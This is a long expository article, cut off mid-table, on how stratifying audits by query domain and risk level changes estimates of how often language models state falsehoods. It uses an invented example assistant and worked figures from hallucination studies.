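# Stratified sampling by domain and risk level in estimating how often language models state falsehoods

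## What an overall falsehood rate averages over

In stratified sampling, a researcher divides a population into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. Auditors can use it to estimate how often a large language model states falsehoods. The population is then the queries that people send to the model, and each stratum is a group of queries, such as those about medicine, law or current events.

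An auditor can also report one falsehood rate for the whole system, the share of its responses that contain a factual error. Because this rate averages over everything people ask, common queries dominate it, and a high error rate in a rare kind of query barely changes it. This problem is most serious for high-stakes strata, the groups of queries where a falsehood is likely to cause serious harm, however common those queries are.

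### How an audit produces a rate

The auditor samples queries, collects the model's response to each, checks the responses for factual errors, and divides the number of responses with an error by the total. The verdict on each response, called its label, can come from human fact-checkers or from an automated grader, which is a language model used in their place.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety documentation for the GPT-5.2 models, reports factual error rates for five areas, including law, finance and news. OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a grading model with web access look for factual errors in the responses. It then used a second model to pick out the prompts in each area.

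The meaning of an overall falsehood rate depends on which queries it averages over. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's factuality on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Such a set is useful for comparing models, and Astra made substantially fewer errors on it than its predecessor. But OpenAI warns that it expects much higher error rates on this set than in ordinary use, because the set consists of cases where earlier models had already gone wrong. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an early proposal for truthfulness standards, suggested measuring a system's average number of negligent falsehoods (those it should have been able to recognise as likely false) over inputs that match real use. It also suggested searching for the system's worst cases.

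### Claims and responses

The claim-level falsehood rate is the share of all claims that are false, and the response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one false claim. The two rates can differ widely for the same system because a response can contain one factual claim or thirty.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured the share of claims and the share of answers that contained errors for eight systems that look up legal texts before answering. On questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a system that paired keyword search with GPT-5 had errors in 1.5% of its claims and 20.1% of its answers. The rates differ because its answers held about 18 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, about 24% of such answers would contain an error. Another system,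 which paired a different search method with GPT-4, had twice the claim-level error rate, at 3.0%, but the same answer-level rate because its answers held only about seven claims.

A developer can lower a claim-level rate by making the model state more true claims, without removing any falsehoods. The response-level rate has the opposite weakness, since a long answer with one small error counts the same as a short answer that is wrong throughout. Of the 30 answers from the keyword-search system that contained a bad claim, 15 contained exactly one.

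The rate also depends on what counts as an error. Das and colleagues counted both claims that the reference material contradicted and claims that it did not support. An unsupported claim may still be true. When they counted only contradicted claims, the rate fell from 20.1% to 10.7%.

Some audits also sort errors by severity. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for an earlier generation of models, shows both the share of incorrect claims and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. These were 12.7% and 22.0% for o3, and 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. Because gpt-5-thinking made more than seven claims per response, it produced roughly one incorrect claim for every three responses. Since only 4.8% of responses contained a major incorrect claim, most of the errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.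 A reviewer who sees "4.8% of responses" without the word "major" would misjudge how often the model errs.

### Strata, weights and the weighted average

Suppose that an auditor has divided all queries into strata, so that every query belongs to exactly one. The falsehood rate within a stratum is its stratum rate, written p_h, where h stands for the stratum. Each stratum also has a weight, W_h, which is usually its share of traffic. The weights add up to 1. The overall rate P, or aggregate rate, is then

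P = Σ W_h × p_h

where the sign Σ means "add up over all strata". This is an identity and needs no statistical assumption. If the model answers N queries and N_h of them fall in stratum h, that stratum produces N_h × p_h responses with a falsehood. Adding these up and dividing by N gives the overall rate, and N_h / N is the weight. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same construction for failures of language models in general, with each weight defined as the probability that a prompt and its response fall in the stratum.

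The theory of estimating P from samples comes from the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, credits the British statistician Arthur Bowley with the name "stratified sampling". Bowley had considered only sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. Neyman showed that the weighted estimate is still correct on average with any other sample sizes, whatever the strata contain, as long as the sample includes something from every stratum. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field from Statistics Canada, credits the 1934 paper with laying the foundations of probability sampling.

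### The example assistant

The example assistant is an invented system that illustrates the identity's effect on a rare stratum. It answers five kinds of query, and the table gives their weights and true response-level falsehood rates. A real auditor would have to estimate these rates.

| Stratum | Weight | Stratum rate | Contribution to the aggregate | Responses with a falsehood, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
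| Casual chat | 80% | 0.5% | 0.40 points | 400 |
| Current events | 10% | 3% | 0.30 points | 300 |
| Medicine | 5% | 6% | 0.30 points | 300 |
| Finance | 4% | 4% | 0.16 points | 160 |
| Law | 1% | 15% | 0.15 points | 150 |
| All queries | 100% | | 1.31 points | 1,310 |

The example assistant's overall falsehood rate is 1.31%, so it would pass a 2% limit set by a customer or regulator, even though about one in seven of its answers on law contains a falsehood.

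Law barely affects the aggregate. If the developer stopped answering legal queries, the remaining 99,000 responses in the table would contain 1,160 with a falsehood, and the aggregate would fall only to 1.17%. The falsehood rate in law could rise from 15% to 84% before the aggregate reached the 2% limit. A developer whose only target is the aggregate therefore has little reason to work on law. Cutting the rate in casual chat from 0.5% to 0.3% would lower the aggregate by 0.16 percentage points, slightly more than removing every legal falsehood would.

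The 1.31% figure correctly gives the chance that a response picked at random from all traffic contains a falsehood, and it is reasonable for tracking one system over time if the mix of queries stays the same. But a person with a legal question cannot use it to judge how far to trust the answer, and a reviewer cannot work out the stratum rates from it, since countless combinations of them give the same overall rate.

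### Sampling error

An auditor who labels only some of the responses gets a rate that differs from the true one by chance, which is called sampling error. For a simple random sample of n responses with a true rate p, the typical size of this error, or standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 labels, the example assistant's aggregate rate has a standard error of 0.36 percentage points, so most samples would give a rate within about 0.7 points of the truth. Auditors usually express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

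The same sample of 1,000 responses is nearly useless for law. It contains ten legal queries on average, and the standard error of a rate from ten labels is 11.3 points. There is about a one in five chance that ten legal responses include no falsehoods, and the auditor would then record a rate of 0% for the worst stratum in the system. A reviewer can catch this by checking how many labels each rate is based on.

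### Two purposes of stratifying

Auditors stratify for two reasons, and the reasons call for different samples.

One reason to stratify is to get a more precise aggregate rate. In a simple random sample, the number of queries from each stratum varies by chance. If a model states falsehoods more often on legal queries, a sample with too many of them will overstate the aggregate rate. Fixing the number of queries from each stratum in advance removes that source of error. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) estimated the average human score in a collection of student essays, using ChatGPT's predicted scores as an aid. Over 20 repeated samples, its stratified estimates varied less than the alternatives.

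Stratifying can improve precision only slightly, though. Suppose the auditor of the example assistant makes the allocation, the division of the sample among strata, proportional to the weights. Of 1,000 labels, casual chat then gets 800 and law gets 10. The standard error of the aggregate falls from 0.360 percentage points to 0.354, which is hardly worth the trouble. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from which responses within each stratum happen to contain a falsehood, and proportional allocation doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

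The other reason to stratify is to get a usable rate for every group, including the rare ones. This usually means giving each stratum the same number of labels. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) did this when checking an automated grader against human experts. It took 15 items from each of nine models and spread them evenly over the grader's score levels, so that common scores would not crowd out borderline ones. The paper notes that its agreement figures therefore describe the grader's reliability on that balanced sample, not its average agreement on the whole benchmark.

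With 200 labels in each of the example assistant's five strata, the standard error for law drops from 11.3 points to 2.5. The aggregate becomes less precise, with a standard error of 0.43 points, because casual chat carries 80% of the weight but now gets only a fifth of the labels. Neyman's allocation, which makes the aggregate most precise, differs from both this allocation and the earlier one. An auditor with a fixed budget has to decide before drawing the sample whether precision matters more for the aggregate or for individual strata. A slightly less precise aggregate seems acceptable if the audit is meant to show whether the assistant is safe to rely on in a rare, high-stakes stratum.

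Sampling equally from each stratum can also lead to an error in the overall rate. On average, those 1,000 labels would include 57 falsehoods, 30 of them in law. An auditor who divided 57 by 1,000 would report 5.7%, more than four times the true aggregate. The auditor has to compute the rate for each stratum first and then take their weighted average. A reviewer who has the weights and the stratum rates can quickly repeat the calculation.

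*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand people from long records of real conversation, used separate samples to describe ordinary traffic and to make comparisons. Its researchers drew 1,227 user messages without regard to whether a good reply required memory of earlier conversation. Only 40 of the usable messages required it, too few for the comparisons they wanted to make. So they added 364 messages that all required memory and used those for the comparisons, but computed every rate describing ordinary traffic from the original, proportional sample alone. They had to exclude the added messages from those rates because that group's share of traffic was unknown. An auditor who samples at random within each stratum and knows each stratum's share of traffic can use all the labels for both purposes.

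## How much falsehood rates differ between domains

Reporting a separate rate for each stratum is worth the extra labeling only if the rates really differ. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 broke down language models' errors by topic or field and often found gaps of 20 percentage points or more. The ranking of domains by error rate is much less stable. Medicine can look twice as error-prone as law in one test and no worse in another, depending on the model and on whether it can search the web.

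Most of these studies count "hallucinations". Every definition of the word includes some kinds of false statement, but many also include other faults, such as citing a source that does not support the claim.

### Topics in real conversations

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) measured errors in real conversations between people and language models. Their data set, AuthenHallu, draws on a public collection of a million chats from April to August 2023. It covers 25 models of that period, so the rates are out of date.

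The researchers kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, and used an algorithm to group them by how similar their opening questions were. They dropped groups that mostly asked for stories or code, because errors in such answers are hard to judge objectively. This left about 25,600 conversations in 24 topics. They sampled 400 of these in proportion to each topic's size, and annotators judged all 800 answers by hand.

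The annotators found hallucinations in 251 answers, or 31.4%. Rates by topic ranged from 0% for the lowest to 60% for mathematics and questions about dates. Greetings were near the bottom. The rate was 36.36% for medicine and health and 28.13% for finance.

The medical and financial samples are too small to show that these models were less reliable on medicine than on finance. The medical rate of 36.36% is 4/11 after rounding, and the financial rate of 28.13% is 9/32. If the rates are shares of answers, and every conversation contributes two, the smallest counts that fit are 8 of 22 medical answers and 9 of 32 financial ones. Larger multiples would also fit, but 800 answers across 24 topics average only about 33 per topic. With the smallest counts, the gap of 8.2 points has a standard error of 13.0 points. For a gap of that size to be twice its standard error, the researchers would have needed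 about ten times as many answers on each of these two topics, or more than 500 of the 800 they had for all 24.

Chance also exaggerates the range from the lowest topic to the highest. If all 24 topics had the same true rate of 31.4%, with 33 answers each, the lowest measured rate would typically be near 16% and the highest near 47%. The two answers in a conversation also tend to be wrong together. The 251 hallucinated answers came from 163 conversations, so 88 conversations had two, compared with about 39 if errors were independent. This makes the standard errors up to a quarter larger and widens the range expected from chance to roughly 12% to 51%. Ren and colleagues measured a still wider range, so some topics probably do differ. The data support a gap between the top and the bottom of the list, but not the order of the topics in the middle, where medicine and finance fall.

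Within each topic, the researchers took the conversations nearest the centre of the group instead of choosing at random, so their rates describe typical questions, and unusual ones may be harder. Only 157 of the 251 hallucinations they counted contradicted known facts, which gives a falsehood rate of 19.6%. Another 85 did not fit the user's request, and nine were inconsistent within the conversation. For example, when a user asked how to make amphetamine, one model described the drug instead, and the annotators counted the answer as a hallucination. The topic rates mix all three kinds, so a high rate may partly reflect answers that missed the point without stating anything false.

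### How models and tools change the order

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is meant to be a hard test in four domains where errors matter. It has 250 opening questions each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each answer, a language model playing the user asks a follow-up question, for three turns in all. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims.

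An automated grader looked up the cited sources and read their full text. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support the claim. Two human annotators also judged about 120 claims, and the grader agreed with their consensus on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three domains with citations and checked up to five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per model and domain. In coding, the grader judged whole answers and looked for software packages, functions and arguments that do not exist.

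The table gives results for three of the models.

| Hallucination rate in HalluHard | Legal cases (claims) | Research questions (claims) | Medical guidelines (claims) | Coding (responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
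| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |

All 15 model configurations that Fan and colleagues tested without web search had a higher falsehood rate on medical guidelines than on legal cases. The gap ranged from 18 to 41 points, far too large for sampling error to explain.

Web search removed the 41-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5's medical and legal rates. The medical rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% and the legal rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, so law became its worst domain by a small margin. That margin may be due to chance, but the loss of the 41-point gap is much less likely to be. The standard error of the legal rate would be 1.2 points if the 1,500 claims were independent. But the claims come from only 100 conversations, and if all the claims in a conversation were right or wrong together, the standard error would be 4.7 points.

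Search affected GPT-5.2-thinking differently. Its medical rate fell by 25 points, but its legal rate rose slightly, and medicine remained clearly worse than law. An auditor who tests a model without search and applies the results to a product that has it could therefore get both the rates and the order of the strata wrong. The amount of reasoning a developer allows can also matter. GPT-5.2's legal rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% at the highest setting, though it did not fall steadily between them.

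The coding column uses a different unit, so its rates can be used to compare models but not to rank coding against the other domains. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate in coding was nearly three times that of Claude Opus 4.5, while their rates in medicine differed by less than three points.

Results on short factual questions also depend on the model. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 such questions on 42 topics in six domains. The models had no tools and were instructed to admit ignorance rather than guess. Each model's score is the percentage of questions it answered correctly minus the percentage it answered incorrectly.

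The highest-scoring model differed by domain. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital or law firm that chose a model by its overall score could pick one that does worse on its own questions than a lower-ranked model.

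Jackson and colleagues' chart of domain results rescales the scores within each domain, so that the best model is green and the worst is red. The chart therefore does not show whether models err more in law than in health. A model with a green cell under "Law" did well compared with the others but could still have a high error rate on legal questions. A reviewer who sees a chart like this in an audit should ask for the unscaled rates.

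The lead can also change within a year. In the first results, according to the technology news site The Decoder, Google's models appeared to do worst of the major commercial ones in every category. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from October 2026 with 3,000 questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. But these changes lowered most models' scores, so they cannot explain why the top score rose from the 4.8 that Claude 4.1 Opus got in the first results. An audit from late 2025 would be of little use for judging the models people use now.

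### Differences within a domain

Falsehood rates may differ between domains partly because some domains involve more obscure facts. Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions about the arts, geography, history, research and science, and found no clear pattern by domain. The kind of fact mattered more. Models often gave wrong answers about obscure but real items, such as works by lesser-known artists or papers with fewer than 50 citations, but were more likely to decline to answer about paintings and papers that did not exist. Fan and colleagues suggest that training data contains enough traces of an obscure item to encourage a guess, but no traces of an invented one. With 50 questions in each category, the experiment could have missed differences of about 10 points between domains.

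If this is true, an auditor can still stratify by domain, since a stratum's falsehood rate is useful whatever causes the errors. But the rate will change if users start asking about rarer things, even if the model stays the same.

Rates of fabricated references can vary widely between fields, even when the task is the same. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for scholarly references in four fields and checked the 69,557 references they gave against three publication databases. The share without a confirmed match was 26.6% in AI research, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes this order to training data, because much AI research is free online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

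Errors were somewhat more strongly associated with the model than with the field (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.236 for model and 0.193 for field). Error rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

All ten models also did worse when Naser asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones. The reported rates are 74.1% and 55.0%. Both are higher than the overall rate of 41.7%, which is impossible if the two groups include all the references and the rates measure the same thing, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

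Naser's rates also depend heavily on how closely a reference had to match a database entry. The databases contained a probable match for 58.3% of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated, but the match scored just below the threshold. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these borderline references, and it found that 71 were real. Accepting the borderline matches would cut the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4% and move GPT-5-nano from second place to fifth among the ten models. It might also change the order of the fields, if borderline matches are more common in some fields than in others.

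Falsehood rates also vary within medicine. Naser cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Treating medicine as a single stratum would average over that difference.

### Why the rates do not belong in one table

For medicine, Ren and colleagues report 36%, Naser reports 39% for biomedicine, and Fan and colleagues report 29% to 96%, depending on the model, but these numbers measure different things.

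Ren and colleagues' figure is a share of answers, and includes answers that did not fit the question. Naser's is a share of references, so it does not measure falsehoods in medical advice given without them. It also applies only when a user asks for references. The ten models produced none in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not request any. Fan and colleagues' figure is a share of claims, and counts a true claim as an error if the cited source does not support it. Unsupported claims made up most of their total. On research questions without web search, 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference, while 83.9% lacked support in the source.

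The term "hallucination rate" can even have a different denominator. Jackson and colleagues define it as the number of incorrect answers divided by all answers that are not fully correct, including partial answers and admissions of ignorance. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. To get the share of all responses that are wrong, one has to multiply by the share that are not correct:

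falsehood rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so 49% of its responses were wrong (0.61 × 0.81). Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, so about 22% of its responses were wrong. In the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon had a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so about 5% of its responses were wrong. Using the published hallucination rates as falsehood rates would therefore overstate how often all three models state falsehoods.

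Question difficulty also differs by design. Jackson and colleagues used several companies' models to filter out questions that were too easy, and Fan and colleagues chose domains full of obscure facts. Like the rates from OpenAI's flagged conversations, the resulting rates don't estimate how often models state falsehoods in ordinary use. Ordinary questions about medicine may be easier than questions about the details of a published guideline.

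Difficulty can also differ between domains within a single study. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from an earlier study of legal research tools, while GPT-5-mini wrote the medical ones from guideline documents, so some of the gap between law and medicine may come from the source of the questions. Error rates rose in later turns of a conversation in the three domains with citations, partly because models repeated their own earlier mistakes, but fell in coding, as the follow-up questions became narrower.

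GPT-5 models have no single falsehood rate in law, and measured rates can differ widely within the domain. Das and colleagues found errors in 1.5% of the claims that a system using GPT-5 made about the GDPR. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2-thinking with web search had errors in 35.6% of its claims about legal cases. Both studies measured errors per claim and counted unsupported claims as errors. But the GDPR system had a collection of legal texts to draw on, while the model in HalluHard had to find its own sources on the web and cite them correctly over three turns.

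According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, across languages and regions. Misrepresentation is broader than falsehood, since an answer can distort a news report by omitting something without stating anything untrue. A 45% rate for news and a 29% rate for medicine therefore do not show that news is the riskier subject.

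Comparisons between domains are safer within one study, because the researchers usually apply the same method throughout. OpenAI's rates by area have this advantage. A reviewer should still check the unit and the definition of an error, because these can change between domains, as in HalluHard's coding column.

### Borrowing a rate

Falsehood rates differ between domains by 20 to 40 percentage points for many models, which is enough to justify stratifying. However, an auditor cannot use this evidence to predict which stratum will be worst in a particular product, or to estimate the rate for a stratum they have not measured.

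Suppose the example assistant's auditor has measured every stratum except law, and estimates the rate for law from Fan and colleagues' results for models without web search. In those results, GPT-5.2-thinking's legal rate was a little under half its medical rate. The assistant's medical rate is 6%, so the auditor enters 3% for law.

The true rate for law is 15%. Because law has a weight of only 1%, the mistake lowers the aggregate from 1.31% to 1.19%, and nobody would suspect an error from the total alone. The table of strata would show law as safer than finance, although law has the highest rate of any stratum. A reviewer could find the error by checking which system produced the responses behind each rate.

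## Defining strata by domain and by risk

An auditor has to define the strata before knowing where the errors are. The choice of strata matters because each stratum's error rate is an average, and like the aggregate rate, it can hide a group of queries where errors are common.

### Requirements for a set of strata

The formula for the aggregate works only if every query belongs to exactly one stratum. If some queries belong to none, the total omits their errors, however large the sample. *Coverage, Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in tests of retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents for material relevant to a query. In one medical test set, 26 topics contained 17.3% of the documents but received only 1.1% of the test queries. The collection had 122 documents about immune cells but only one query on the subject.

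Gaps can also come from cleaning the data. About 48,000 conversations passed the first filters that Ren and colleagues applied to their chat data, but their 24 topics cover only 25,600 of them. That is acceptable for a research data set, but an auditor whose product answers the other kinds of question needs an "other" stratum for whatever fits nowhere else, and should sample it like the rest.

Some queries belong to more than one domain. A question about whether a redundancy payment is taxable, for instance, concerns both law and finance. If the auditor counts the query in both strata, the weights add up to more than 100% and any error in the answer counts twice. A written rule can settle such cases, for example by assigning the query to the domain where a wrong answer would do more harm.

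Klearman and colleagues add two practical conditions: the strata should not depend on the system under test, and people should be able to describe each stratum in words. A stratum of "questions the assistant answers confidently" fails the first condition. It would contain different questions for each assistant, so the assistants' rates of false statements would not be comparable.

### Subject lists and clusters

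The simplest source of strata is a list of subjects, such as the five the example assistant uses. Readers understand it at once, and it can stay the same from one audit to the next. However, it contains only the subjects its author thought of. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a paper on finding fine-grained performance differences between language models, points out that it is often hard to know beforehand which groups matter.

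Clustering software can find subjects that nobody listed. It converts each query into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups queries whose numbers are close together. Someone still has to choose the number of groups. Ren and colleagues compared groupings of 10 to 50 clusters in steps of five, chose 45 for the opening questions, and had GPT-4o name each cluster from its most typical keywords.

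Some of the groups would make poor strata. One combines recipes with dangerous requests, with keywords including "pizza", "cake", "bomb" and "meth". Its hallucination rate of 17.65% may not be accurate for either kind of question. Another combines legal concepts with philosophy, which leaves law without a group of its own. Several of the original 45 groups had no recognisable subject, only keywords in alphabetical order from "equal" to "equations".

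Clustering also doesn't account for the consequences of a false answer. "How much ibuprofen can I take?" and "How much ibuprofen can my baby take?" would probably fall in the same group. If the auditor clusters new traffic for each audit, the groups may also change, which makes their rates hard to compare over time. A better use of the software is to run it on old traffic, look for subjects missing from the list, and define those subjects in words.

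### How existing rules mark consequential topics

An auditor can also group queries by how much harm a false answer could do. Google has done something similar for web pages since at least 2013. It pays people to rate the quality of search results and tells them to apply stricter standards to topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life".

Google first defined the YMYL category largely by type of page. According to *Explaining YMYL* (Rijo, 2026), the 2013 version included any page that people used for a monetary transaction, which would cover most online shops. A later version listed subjects such as news, finance, shopping and health. In July 2022, Google replaced that list with a definition based on potential harm (Search Engine Land, 2022).

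Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) classify a topic as "Your Money or Your Life" if content about it could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society. A topic can qualify because it is dangerous in itself, as violent extremism is, or because inaccurate information about it could cause harm, as with the symptoms of a heart attack.

Google treats the category as a spectrum. Advice on when to go to the emergency room clearly belongs to it, advice on how often to replace a toothbrush might, and advice on how often to wash jeans does not. News about ongoing violence belongs, but news about a local basketball game does not. For unclear cases, Google asks raters whether a careful person would seek out experts to prevent harm and even minor inaccuracies could cause harm, or whether most people would be content to ask their friends.

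These examples show why a subject list alone is a poor guide to risk, since health and news each contain both high-risk and low-risk topics. Risk can also differ within a single illness. According to Rijo, Google accepts first-hand experience in a forum thread on coping with liver cancer treatment, but wants experts for information about treatment options and life expectancy.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems by their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. Because the Act does not classify queries, a general assistant stays in the same legal category when someone asks it about chest pain. The list therefore cannot replace an auditor's strata, but the Act's criteria for adding new uses can help define them. These criteria include the extent of the possible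 harm, whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome, and whether those affected are in a vulnerable position.

### Criteria for risk levels

For individual queries, an auditor can work with four criteria.

| Criterion | Question to ask about the query | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | What could happen if the user follows a false answer? | How often to replace a toothbrush | The highest safe dose of a painkiller for a child |
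| Acting without checking | Is the user likely to act before consulting anyone else? | Background reading before a doctor's appointment | What to do about chest pain right now |
| Reversibility | Could the user undo the result? | Choosing a savings account that is easy to close | The deadline for appealing a court decision |
| Vulnerability | Is the user badly placed to notice an error or bear its cost? | An accountant checking a tax rule | A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer |

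The auditor needs a rule for combining the four criteria. One option is to call a query high-risk if a false answer could cause serious harm and at least one of the other three criteria also points to higher risk. Adding up points for all four seems worse, because low scores on the other three could keep the total low even when a false answer could kill someone.

Whoever assigns the risk level should see the query and its context but not the model's response. A wrong answer about a drug dose looks more dangerous than a correct one, so someone who had read the responses might put more of the wrong ones in the high-risk group. That would inflate the high-risk group's falsehood rate and understate the low-risk group's.

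User vulnerability is the hardest criterion to apply, since a short query may reveal nothing about the person who wrote it. An auditor can sometimes infer vulnerability from the product, for example by assuming that most users of a homework assistant for schools are children.

### Combining domain and risk

Each combination of a domain and a risk level can be a stratum. Suppose 80% of the example assistant's medical queries are about general wellness, with a falsehood rate of 2%, and 20% are about doses or urgent symptoms, with a falsehood rate of 22%.

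| Medical queries | Weight | Falsehood rate | Responses with a falsehood, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wellness | 4% | 2% | 80 |
| Doses and urgent symptoms | 1% | 22% | 220 |
| All medicine | 5% | 6% | 300 |

The falsehood rate for medicine is still 6%, well below the 15% for law. But the questions about doses and urgent symptoms have the highest rate of any group so far, and they are as common as legal questions. If an audit stratified only by domain, the developer would work on law first.

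The 6% falsehood rate for medicine can also fall while the rate for questions about doses and urgent symptoms stays the same. If the developer halved the rate for wellness questions, the medical rate would fall to 5.2%. If questions about doses and urgent symptoms dropped from 20% of medical queries to 10%, the medical rate would fall to 4% without any change to the model.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem for predictive models whose performance differs between groups of people. They show that even the best possible model can perform better for some groups than for others when the groups contain different mixes of cases, and they suggest adjusting for the mix before drawing conclusions about fairness. Comparisons between domains need the same caution, since users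 may ask harder questions in one domain than in another.

Combining two factors can also reveal a problem that neither shows alone. In the Gender Shades study of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs, error rates were higher for women with darker skin than for women overall or people with darker skin overall. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a guide to evaluations that report results separately for different groups, gives this example and for this reason recommends reporting results for combined groups as well as single ones.

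Stratifying by risk alone would also lose information. If the auditor pooled legal queries with those about doses and urgent symptoms, the combined stratum would have a falsehood rate of 18.5%. That is an adequate warning, but the developer would not know whether the medical or the legal answers needed more work.

Not every domain needs both risk levels, so the auditor could split medicine and leave the other four domains whole, for six strata in total. The rules should also cover risky questions that appear where they aren't expected. For example, someone chatting about their weekend might mention that they have stopped taking insulin. Such a query should count as a high-risk medical one, whatever its tone. If only 0.5% of casual chat were like this, these queries would make up 400 of every 100,000, compared with 1,000 for all of law.

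### Hidden groups within a stratum

Medical imaging researchers have raised the concern that an acceptable average can hide groups on which a model performs badly. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used the term "hidden stratification" for data with unrecognised subgroups that affect a model's performance.

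Their clearest example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the researchers scored the two groups separately, the model reached 0.94 on patients with a drain and only 0.77 on those without.

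About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had already been treated with a drain, so these cases dominated the overall score. The model was worse at finding collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, whose lives could depend on the diagnosis, but the overall score did not show this.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. An expert can list the subgroups in advance and label every test case, which is thorough but slow, and misses any subgroup the expert does not think of. An auditor can look for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare group that produces few errors. Software can cluster the cases and compare error rates between clusters. This worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one, but it did not separate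 the known subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

A later paper, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), supports the main claim. The researchers used software to divide chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions into 15 groups each. In the X-rays, they consistently found groups where the model was less than 60% accurate, although it was about 90% accurate in most groups. They found no group that bad when they divided the same images by recorded attributes such as age and sex. In an audit of a language model, the equivalent attributes might be the user's country or subscription type, which are easy to obtain but may have little to do with where the model fails.

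However, the software used by Bissoto and colleagues grouped images partly by what the tested model had predicted. This helps find failures, but another model would produce different groups, so they do not meet Klearman and colleagues' condition for fair comparison. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also objects that many clustering methods use a neural network's internal representation of the data, and training teaches networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to their task. If that variation causes the errors, the clusters may not reflect it.

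Human review of every suspected group is expensive, but software may reduce how much is needed. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) let software choose which errors a person should check for a shared pattern. In a test on toxic comments, the best methods identified several groups with competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available information about which comments belonged to them, and significantly outperformed the baselines. People had already defined these groups, so the result is weaker evidence about finding groups nobody suspects.

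### Hiding a rate by merging strata

An auditor can recreate the problem by merging strata. The table shows the example assistant's legal queries in progressively larger groups.

| Reported stratum | Weight | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1% | 15% |
| Law and medicine | 6% | 7.5% |
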